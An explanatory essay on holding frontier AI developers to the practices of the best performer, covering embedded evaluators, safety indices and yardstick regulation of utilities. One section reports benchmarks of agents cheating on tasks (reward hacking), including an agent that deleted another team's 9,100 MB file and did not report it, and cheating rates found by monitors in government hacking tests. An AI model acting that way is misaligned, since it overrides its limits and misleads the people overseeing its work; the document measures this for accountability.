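# Setting AI safety expectations from the practices of the best-performing developer

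## From one developer's practice to an expectation of all developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, take different precautions against the harm their models could do. For example, one lets outside experts work among its staff, while another tests its own models and publishes a summary. Regulators, courts, index makers and buyers can turn such differences into expectations by identifying the best performer and asking why the others do not match it. The best performer is the company, or the particular model, with the best verified result on one stated practice or outcome, so it can change from one measure to the next. Regulators of water and power companies have set targets by comparing companies for decades. The method is new to AI safety, and much depends on how far one company's example applies to the others.

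Most of the difficulties appear in a case from October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a team of outside evaluators what it calls "employee-like access". The team comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, because some of the material would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore see the material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

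Rivals agreed with the principle of embedding evaluators, but developers disagree over how much is practical. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites calls for embedded evaluators from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged employee-level access in September. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors whose access depends on what each evaluation needs. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. It may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these terms, welcomed the arrangement but found that it fell short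 of Altman's pledge. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets.

### The argument in steps

Can an outsider now say that every frontier developer should give evaluators the access that Anthropic gives? The reasoning, written out, runs like this:

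1. Developer A does X.
2. So X is possible.
3. The other developers are like A in the respects that matter for X.
4. X is worth what it costs.
5. So it is reasonable to expect X of every developer.

The fact that A does X is an existence proof, meaning that a single example shows X is possible. A frontier developer can therefore let outside evaluators work among its staff. A smaller developer might still be unable to afford this, or the evaluators might find too little to justify the effort. Those objections concern how similar the developers are and whether the practice is worth its cost, and each needs its own evidence.

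*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, examines what one company's commitments imply for others. When a company commits to a specific measure, such as engaging outside auditors or publishing detailed capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which extra precautions begin), the paper treats this as "evidence against claims that such commitments are impractical or premature". The commitment also gives other companies a concrete example to work from. However, the paper cautions that it is unclear whether a practice that is effective for one company would transfer to another.

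One developer's example is stronger evidence against the objection that a safety practice is impractical than against the objection that it is premature. A company that follows a practice for a year largely refutes the claim that no company can. Its example does much less to refute the claim that the methods are unsettled and that companies adopting them now would lock in a poor version, since the early adopter may be making that mistake itself.

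The argument can also go wrong before likeness or cost comes up, if X means different things at different steps. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want *all* frontier AI companies to embed evaluators, on several conditions. Evaluators should keep full editorial control. The companies they evaluate should not own or govern them, and no payment should depend on what they find. Each company should host several evaluation organisations with different expertise. Anthropic's arrangement meets some of these conditions. The company says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they evaluate, and it is working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR. But Anthropic can also require redactions, so its example shows that a developer can give evaluators employee-like access while keeping a right of redaction. The example leaves open whether a frontier developer can accept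 evaluators who publish as they see fit, which is often what the people who most want the expectation are asking for.

Whether two developers are similar enough to compare depends on the practice in question, because they differ in size, money, what they sell and how they release their models, and not every difference matters to every practice. Release is the clearest example. Under closed release, people reach a model only through the developer's own servers, products or selected partners. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained parameters that determine its output, anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that the original developer cannot oversee or control these copies. A developer of open-weight models could host evaluators in its offices before release, much as Anthropic does, but it could not copy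 a rival's practice of monitoring every user's requests for signs of misuse, because most of those requests never reach it. A fair comparison also has to allow for circumstances that a company's management did not choose. How a company releases its models is mostly a choice, so it is harder to say how much allowance it deserves.

When a developer adopts a practice, it shows that it was willing to accept the drawbacks. Anthropic provided a starker example than embedded evaluators when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next Claude model from November to January. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company cited security and alignment, that it also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future ones, and that it wants other developers to follow. A developer can clearly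 wait six weeks, but the wait may or may not improve safety enough, and a company that is behind may lose more by waiting than one that is ahead. When several industry leaders called for a slowdown in September, Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed domestic and global competition, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated effort.

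The first company to adopt a practice may also gain an advantage that later adopters will not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is one interested party's recollection. If it is right, a practice benefits the leader partly by setting it apart, and that benefit shrinks as others copy the practice.

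Even a sound version of the argument takes the best that any company does as its standard, and the best may be poor. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading by example on these grounds: he considers the "top" to which the company wants to pull its rivals "woefully inadequate". Stelling and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring companies against criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries, so even the best performer can do badly. Comparing developers can show that a company does less than it could, but showing that any of them does enough requires a standard from outside the comparison.

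### Commitments, practices and outcomes

"Developer A does X" can mean that A has published a commitment to do X, that A actually does X, or that A has achieved the result X is meant to produce. For example, Altman's pledge in September to host embedded evaluators was a commitment, and having six METR employees work in that role in October was a practice. The outcome would be a reduction in risk, for instance if the evaluators found a dangerous flaw and the company fixed it.

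Most comparisons between developers so far rest at least partly on commitments, because commitments are public. Their usual source is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared only these frameworks, leaving out research papers and model cards (reports on a model's abilities and tests, issued at its release). They reasoned that a framework is a formal promise about continuing conduct, and that counting everything else companies publish would favour the large ones, because the amount varies so much between companies.

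Scoring companies on their written frameworks can misrepresent what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company with strong internal practices but a thin framework will also score below one with a better-written framework. In 2022, Anthropic described searching for failures in its models without a fixed list of what to look for. Stelling and colleagues ask whether, if Anthropic's current framework does not mention this, it is a sustained practice that deserves credit or an experiment that ended. They conclude that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot tell a company that does more than it says from one that does less.

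An auditor can confirm that a developer follows a practice without confirming that it achieves the intended outcome. A developer can hire auditors who lack the skill or independence to find anything, or set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The think tank Brookings makes the same point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

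*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the first product of METR's access, examines how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. As the agreement allowed, METR disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers can therefore be fairly sure that the practice is real, but they have to take much more on trust about what it revealed.

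One developer's example shows different things depending on whether it is a commitment, a practice or a measured outcome. A commitment shows that the company was willing to put something in writing, a practice shows that at least one company can do it, and a measured outcome shows that it worked there. Outcomes would be the best basis for an expectation, since a regulator could then let each developer choose its own means. They are also the hardest to measure, because the catastrophes that safety frameworks address are rare or have never happened, whereas hospitals can count deaths and infections.

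### Two ideas from utility regulation

Utility regulators faced a version of this problem long ago. A local water or electricity company has no competitor, and it knows its own costs better than the regulator does. If the regulator lets it set prices to cover whatever it spends, it has little reason to spend less. Yardstick regulation sets a firm's price or target from the performance of similar firms, called comparators, instead of from its own costs. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) gave the idea its formal model.

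The other idea is the efficiency frontier, the best results that observed firms achieve for given inputs. (The term is unrelated to "frontier" AI.) An analyst plots what each company spends against what it delivers, then draws a line through the companies that get the most for their money. The distance between that line and a company below it is a first estimate of how much the company could improve. For AI developers, the inputs would include the staff, computing power and time that go into safety, but Anthropic, for example, says it cannot publish some information about compute and training. Researchers mostly have scores without inputs, such as the peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

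### Who sets the expectation, and how firmly

The stricter an expectation is, the more support the argument for it needs. The mildest form is a public comparison. AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute (in its AI Safety Index) and SaferAI, for example, rate developers and publish the results. No developer has to respond, although Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often do when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. For a public comparison, the fact that one developer already follows a practice provides most of the support needed. A company that is compared unfairly can object in public, and the harm is mainly to its reputation.

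Under a comply-or-explain duty, a company must either adopt the practice or state publicly why it has not. Corporate governance codes often work this way. The duty suits cases where nobody is sure how similar the companies are, because a company that differs must explain and defend the difference. Its weakness is that writing a well-worded explanation can be easier than complying.

A binding requirement carries a penalty, and whoever writes it must settle the questions of similarity and cost in advance for every company it covers. Existing laws only partly turn one developer's practice into a duty for all. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Each company is therefore held to its own commitments rather than the best performer's. In the European Union, providers of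 the riskiest general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply frameworks that meet specified criteria.

Standards bodies, buyers and courts set expectations as well as regulators. Standards bodies write down what counts as competent work, and laws and contracts then refer to those standards. Buyers can make a practice a condition of purchase, and businesses that build on a developer's model have a reason to do so because they may inherit its operational and legal risks. Courts act after harm has occurred. Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, wants AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", even if they have complied with AI legislation. In such a case, a claimant could make the five-step argument to a judge by pointing to a precaution that a competitor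 took and asking why the defendant did not take it.

Developers also promote their own practices. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like forces to spread them. The company went further with embedded evaluators. It adopted the practice unilaterally, and in November Amodei included it among five principles for federal legislation. A developer in that position knows more than anyone about whether the practice works. It also has an interest in the answer, because a law requiring what it already does would put most of the new cost on its competitors.

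## Finding which developer performs best, and at what

To hold developers to the standard of the best performer, someone has to work out who that is. This means choosing which practice to compare, whether to compare companies or single models, what to accept as evidence and how to turn the evidence into a score. Any of these choices can change who comes first. Recent comparisons have ranked Anthropic, IBM or OpenAI first, depending on what they measured. Someone then has to check the winner's record.

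### Choosing the practice, the unit and the evidence

A practice has to be specific enough that two people reading the same evidence would usually agree on whether a company follows it. "Takes risk seriously" is too vague. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI break risk management into 65 criteria and attach a checklist to each. One criterion concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To meet it, a safety framework has to state a tolerance for each kind of risk, for example as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons.

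The unit of comparison can be a company or a model. A whistleblowing policy covers a whole company, while a tendency to cheat on tasks belongs to a particular model and can change with the next release. Some comparisons use one model to represent its company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on what it discloses about its flagship model, so a company's score can change because its flagship has changed. Mistral lost a point because its flagship was an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

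Most comparisons start from public documents, and people searching them can miss relevant information. Six companies in the transparency index submitted no report of their own, so the index team searched for their disclosures by hand while an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources. For each company, the agent found information the team had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and the team found information the agent had missed on an average of 8. Wan and colleagues then sent every company its draft scores, and the exchanges that followed raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody found the evidence, and companies that respond to their draft scores have an advantage.

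### Scoring what companies have promised

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Their criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (for example with security measures and safeguards against misuse), and governing the whole process. Within each dimension, criteria the researchers consider more important count for more.

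Each company scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A bare mention scores 10%, a partial treatment with few details 25%, and a thorough one with minor gaps 75%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice.

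The peer ceiling, which combines the best score on each criterion using the same weights, was 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
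| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be an adoption problem. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, but most AI companies have not written these mature practices into their frameworks. In risk analysis the ceiling itself is low, which could be an innovation problem, since mature methods may not yet exist. Risk treatment shows a similar contrast. The ceiling is 74% for measures such as protecting a model from theft, where companies can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity, but only 40% for measures such as safeguards against misuse.

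The best-performer method works well for an adoption problem, because a regulator can point a company to a worked example. With an innovation problem, holding every developer to the best existing practice could spread a weak method across the industry, so research may be a better use of effort.

Some criteria have no leader. None of the 12 frameworks committed its company to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so a regulator that based its target on even the best of these frameworks would not require it. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want something very close to this commitment when they ask for full editorial control.

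### Reading the peer ceiling

Suppose an index has two equally weighted criteria. Company A scores 80 on the first and 20 on the second, while company B scores 20 and 80, so each averages 50. The peer ceiling uses the best score on each criterion, so it is 80, although neither company has shown that a single developer can score 80 on both.

There may be a reason why no developer has done both well. If both practices need the same few security engineers, developer A may have scored 20 on the second criterion because it put its engineers to work on the first. Practices can also conflict directly. A company that publishes detailed tests of its safeguards is more transparent, but may also help attackers get around them.

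In SaferAI's results, Anthropic's framework scored highest, 16 points above the median but 20 points below the 54% that a framework combining every leading practice would score. No company had put all of those practices into one framework. Companies have therefore shown that each leading practice is possible separately, and that Anthropic's combination is possible, but not that a single framework can score 54%.

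A company could easily copy the best written promise from each rival, but carrying them all out would be harder. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is not one of the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, for example, scored 90% for its management risk committee, and no other company scored above 25%. The paper suggests that the leading developers could learn from these companies, or that these companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to implement them. A regulator would need to know which explanation applies to G42 before using it as an example for OpenAI.

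The ceiling also tends to be too high because scorers make mistakes in both directions, and the highest of 12 scores is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. Adding a thirteenth company can raise the ceiling but never lower it. An index maker who wants a target that a real company has met should use the best single company's score, or at least print it beside the ceiling.

### Grades from a panel of experts

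The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than companies' promises. The Summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3 from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew. They graded against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

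Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0). OpenAI followed with 2.28, on the border between C and C+, and Google DeepMind got a C (2.01). Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The domain leaders are those the institute names, even where a rival has the same letter grade.

| Domain | Leader | Next best |
|---|---|---|
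| Risk assessment | OpenAI (C+) | Anthropic and Google DeepMind (C+) |
| Current harms | Anthropic (B-) | OpenAI and Google DeepMind (C) |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic (B-) | OpenAI (C+) |
| Existential safety | Anthropic (D+) | OpenAI (D+) |
| Governance and accountability | Anthropic (B) | OpenAI (C) |
| Information sharing | Anthropic (B+) | OpenAI and Google DeepMind (B-) |

The overall grade combines commitments, practices and outcomes. The safety frameworks domain covers published promises, risk assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, and current harms includes benchmark results and recorded incidents. The developer with the highest overall grade is therefore a poor guide to any particular expectation. For example, Anthropic has a better overall grade than OpenAI, but two reviewers considered OpenAI's testing the broadest, so OpenAI's practice is the better model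 for expecting all developers to test for a wide range of dangers.

The best grade for existential safety, which concerns preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities, is only a D+. As in SaferAI's study, some practices had no leader. No company had run human uplift trials (controlled experiments on how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm) on the flagship models that the institute examined.

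### Counting disclosures

Wan and colleagues use a simpler scoring method. Their index has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two team members independently scored each of the 13 companies. They agreed on 89% of their 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

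IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history. Writer came second with 72 and AI21 Labs third with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image generator company Midjourney tied for last place with 14 each.

| Edition | Average score | Top score | Indicators met by at least one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | 82 |
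| 2024 | 58 | 85 | 96 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | 97 or 98 |

The figure of 97 or 98 follows from the detailed results for 2025. IBM by itself met 95 of the 100 indicators. Of the five it missed, no company met the one on overlap between training data and test questions or the one on whether outsiders can reproduce the tests of a model's safeguards. Writer and Anthropic met two more between them, because Writer met every indicator on usage data and Anthropic met every one on acceptable use policies. The results do not show whether any company met the fifth.

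The fall in the average exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. The team kept only nine indicators unchanged in 2025 and deliberately made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's summary page for the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did withdraw information they had previously shared. OpenAI, for example, stopped naming its compute provider.

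The last column of the table shows the companies' combined best, which works like a peer ceiling. In 2023 the top company was 28 points below it, so a critic could reasonably have said that the combination was untested. In 2025 IBM almost reached it, meeting nearly every indicator that any company met, including six that no other company did. Disclosures may also be easier to combine than other safety practices, since publishing one fact seldom stops a company from publishing another.

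IBM is an imperfect example because it differs from the leading developers. It estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total. A developer that spends far more and worries about rivals copying its methods can argue that disclosure would hurt it more than it hurts IBM.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. But they report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher, giving it a C and Meta a D+.

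Much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counts. SaferAI's study gives credit only for explicit commitments in a framework, while the other two organisations also consider material such as published safety research and model cards. Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and it earned SaferAI's highest score for this kind of risk modelling. It also has more on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary wording, such as that its safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary".

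Weights also matter when scores are this close. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind on three of SaferAI's four dimensions, but lower on risk treatment, by 20% to 27%. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. A regulator who treated the published order as a finding about the companies would be relying on the decision to weight the four dimensions equally.

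Differences in scope don't fully explain the disagreement. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted SaferAI's evidence, but had its own reviewers assign the grades. They still put Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C-). The reviewers chose their own weights and used later evidence, from after both companies had updated their frameworks.

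Comparisons between the two companies can still be useful. One could ask Google DeepMind why it does not publish threat scenarios as concrete as Meta's, and ask Meta why its framework covers fewer kinds of risk than Google DeepMind's. Those questions are easier to answer than why one company scored a point lower overall.

### Measuring what models do

Tests of models give more direct evidence of outcomes than documents do. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them, and keep the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

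*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

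OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Gray Swan recorded only 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, another Google DeepMind model.

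Google DeepMind therefore has no single cheating rate. The two models average about 35%, but neither is close to that figure, and a meaningful company-wide rate would have to weight each model by how much people use it. A buyer needs the rate for the model they are considering. A regulator can use the gap between the two. If Google DeepMind objected that its circumstances differ from OpenAI's, the regulator could ask why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats so much more than Gemini 4 Neon when both come from the same company, though the models may differ in age, size or cost.

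The order changes when the test is about guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises models for guessing instead of admitting that they do not know. A model's "hallucination rate" is how often it gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, when it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut this rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the best record on cheating, was at 59% in the firm's November results. The firm's October figures for three other models were lower: 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

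A model with a lower hallucination rate can still give more false answers, because the rate is calculated only over the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20, for a rate of 60%. A second model answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 18 of the other 60, for a rate of 30%.

A single benchmark can have several leaders. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the highest combined score for knowledge and reliability, and Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining almost every question it would get wrong, however little it knows, so leading on this measure does not make MiniCPM5-1B a sensible general standard for OpenAI.

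Two tests of the same behaviour can also rank developers differently. The British government's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking abilities, with 475 runs per model. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. An Anthropic model therefore did better than three of OpenAI's, the reverse of the order in Gray Swan's results. Neither result refutes the other, because the Institute tested older models on different tasks, but any claim about who cheats least has to name the model and the test.

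### Checking the leader's record

These comparisons are good enough to challenge a company that lags behind, but they are a weaker basis for penalising it, because most of them rely on the leader's own account of what it does. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A regulator should check that the leader follows a practice before holding other companies to it.

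The first step is to check that the practice is still current. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that drops the commitment to pause unilaterally, so anyone citing the 34% score should read the new version before quoting the old one as an example.

The next kind of evidence shows that the company does what it has written down. An auditor can look at records and interview staff, but what the audit can show depends on its scope. In its older framework, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviews could not have shown whether the company's tests would catch a dangerous model.

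Past cases are often more informative than policies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Someone checking a whistleblowing channel should therefore ask what happened to the last few people who used it.

The details of a practice can also matter more than its name. The institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing, but OpenAI indicated that this testing finished only after the model had been used broadly inside the company. A rule that copied this practice would let a developer's staff use a new model widely before outsiders had finished testing it. Reviewers also found that payments from developers limited the independence of some external testing. A regulator that wants independent testing before internal use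 would have to require more than OpenAI has demonstrated.

Claims about outcomes need a different check. A second tester should be able to get a similar result, using questions the developer has not seen and a stated version and setting of the model. The lead should also be larger than chance would produce. In the British tests, the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about six runs out of 475, which is too small to call either model better. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to find cheating and warns that it may miss some instances, so the reported figures are lower bounds. If a monitor misses more of one model's cheating than another's, the ranking can be wrong.

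A regulator should also find out whether the lead lasts. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. One good year may be enough to show that others could adopt a practice that takes few resources, such as publishing a policy. If the practice takes many, it would be worth waiting to see whether the leader keeps it up when a rival is about to release a better model.

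## Choosing the level: the average, the top quarter or the single best

Once a regulator knows which company performs best, it has to decide how close to that performance the others must come. Based on SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, a target would be 18% if set at the median, 24% at the third-best company and 34% at the best. Utility regulators have usually set targets less demanding than the single best company's performance. Some of their reasons apply to AI safety, but others applied only because they were setting prices.

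### The original yardstick is an average

In Shleifer's model, a local monopoly supplies a service at a unit cost of c. It can lower c by spending R(c), for example on better equipment, and each further reduction costs more than the last. Customers buy q(p) units at price p. The regulator sets the price and can also pay the firm a lump sum T, so the firm's profit is:

(p − c) × q(p) + T − R(c)

Lowering the unit cost slightly saves money on every unit sold, so the saving is proportional to q(p). The extra spending this takes is −R'(c), the rate at which R rises as c falls. Cutting costs is worthwhile until the two are equal, which gives the efficient level:

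−R'(c) = q(p), with p = c

A regulator usually does not know R, so it cannot calculate this level. If the regulator covers the firm's own costs, the firm makes zero profit whatever it does.

Shleifer's solution is to use other firms' figures. The regulator sets the price at m, the mean unit cost of the other firms, and pays a lump sum S, the mean of what they spent on cutting costs. The firm's profit becomes:

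(m − c) × q(m) + S − R(c)

The firm's own decisions do not change m or S, so it keeps everything it saves. It maximizes its profit by choosing c so that −R'(c) = q(m). Identical firms all make the same choice, so c equals m and every firm reaches the efficient cost. The price then covers each firm's unit cost, and the lump sum covers its spending.

Shleifer's mechanism compares each firm with the average of the others, not the best of them. If the firms are identical, this choice makes no difference because they all end up with the same cost. The level matters only when firms get different results, and the right level then depends on why the results differ. The mechanism extends to differences the regulator can observe, but not to hidden ones.

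The theory also requires a regulator that is willing to let a firm fail. A firm whose costs stay above m loses money, and that threat makes it economise. If the regulator raises the price to rescue the firm, other firms learn that high costs lead to high prices. A regulator may find it hard to refuse a rescue when the firm supplies a city's water.

Shleifer's own example is Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people. It pays hospitals a fixed amount for each patient with a given diagnosis, based on average costs across hospitals. A hospital that treats a patient for less keeps the difference, and one that spends more bears the loss.

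### Setting the target too high

Suppose each firm sells 4 units whatever the price, and must spend R(c) = (10 − c)²/2 to lower its unit cost to c. A firm that spends nothing has a unit cost of 10. The efficient unit cost is 6, where −R'(c) = 10 − c equals the 4 units sold, and reaching it takes spending of 8. Supplying the 4 units then costs 32, including that spending, compared with 40 if the firm does nothing.

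Now suppose the regulator takes its target from a firm with a unit cost of 4, which has a natural advantage such as a clean spring close to its customers. If the target is a price, the other firms receive 4 for each unit. They still choose a unit cost of 6, because cutting further would cost more than it saved. Each loses 2 on every unit, or 8 in total, and its customers gain the same 8. The mistake is unfair to the firm and could bankrupt it, but it does not waste anything directly. (If lower prices led customers to buy more, the firm would have reason to cut its costs somewhat further.)

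If the regulator instead makes a unit cost of 4 mandatory, each firm has to raise its spending from 8 to 18. It spends 10 more to save 8, so 2 is wasted. An overly demanding price target mainly changes who pays, whereas an overly demanding mandate also makes firms do things that are not worth their cost. Most proposals for AI developers are closer to mandates.

### What utility regulators chose

Ofwat, the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales, decides every five years how much revenue each company may collect. It uses statistical models to estimate what an average company would spend in each company's conditions, then divides actual spending by that estimate to get an efficiency score. A company with a score of 0.95 spent 5% less than the model predicted. Ofwat then picks a benchmark company and reduces every company's modelled costs to match the benchmark's score. This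 reduction is called the catch-up challenge.

Ofwat's *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) defends the level it chose in its 2019 review. The scores for supplying water show how much depended on that choice:

| Possible benchmark in 2019 | Efficiency score | Cut to modelled costs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | none |
| Upper quartile (fifth of 17 companies) | 0.96 | 3.9% |
| Fourth company (Ofwat's choice) | 0.95 | 4.6% |
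| Second company (Yorkshire Water) | 0.93 | about 7% |
| Best company (Portsmouth Water) | 0.79 | about 21% |

Ofwat said it could have used the best company as the benchmark if its models had captured everything that affects costs and the data had contained no noise. Because the models are imperfect, it moved only part of the way from the average towards the best, roughly a quarter of the distance for water supply. It was cautious partly because Portsmouth Water was so far ahead. In wastewater, Ofwat chose the third-ranked of ten companies.

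Ofwat had planned to use the upper quartile, which is three quarters of the way up a ranking of companies from least to most efficient. It chose a slightly tougher benchmark after seeing that 12 of the 17 companies expected to spend less than an upper-quartile allowance would give them. Eight expected to beat even the tougher benchmark. Ofwat also noted that the companies it was comparing were long-standing monopolies, so even the efficient ones were probably less efficient than companies facing competition.

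Companies that reject Ofwat's decision can have the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) remake it, and four did so after the 2019 review. The CMA's *Summary of Final Determinations* (2021) returned to the upper quartile for those four. The CMA considered this level challenging, but wanted to allow for the limits of its models and the risk of leaving a company too little money for basic services. For Anglian Water, the catch-up challenge took £66 million off modelled costs of about £3.5 billion over five years. To limit the damage from a wrong estimate, the CMA also decided that a company would bear 55% of any overspend and its customers would pay the rest.

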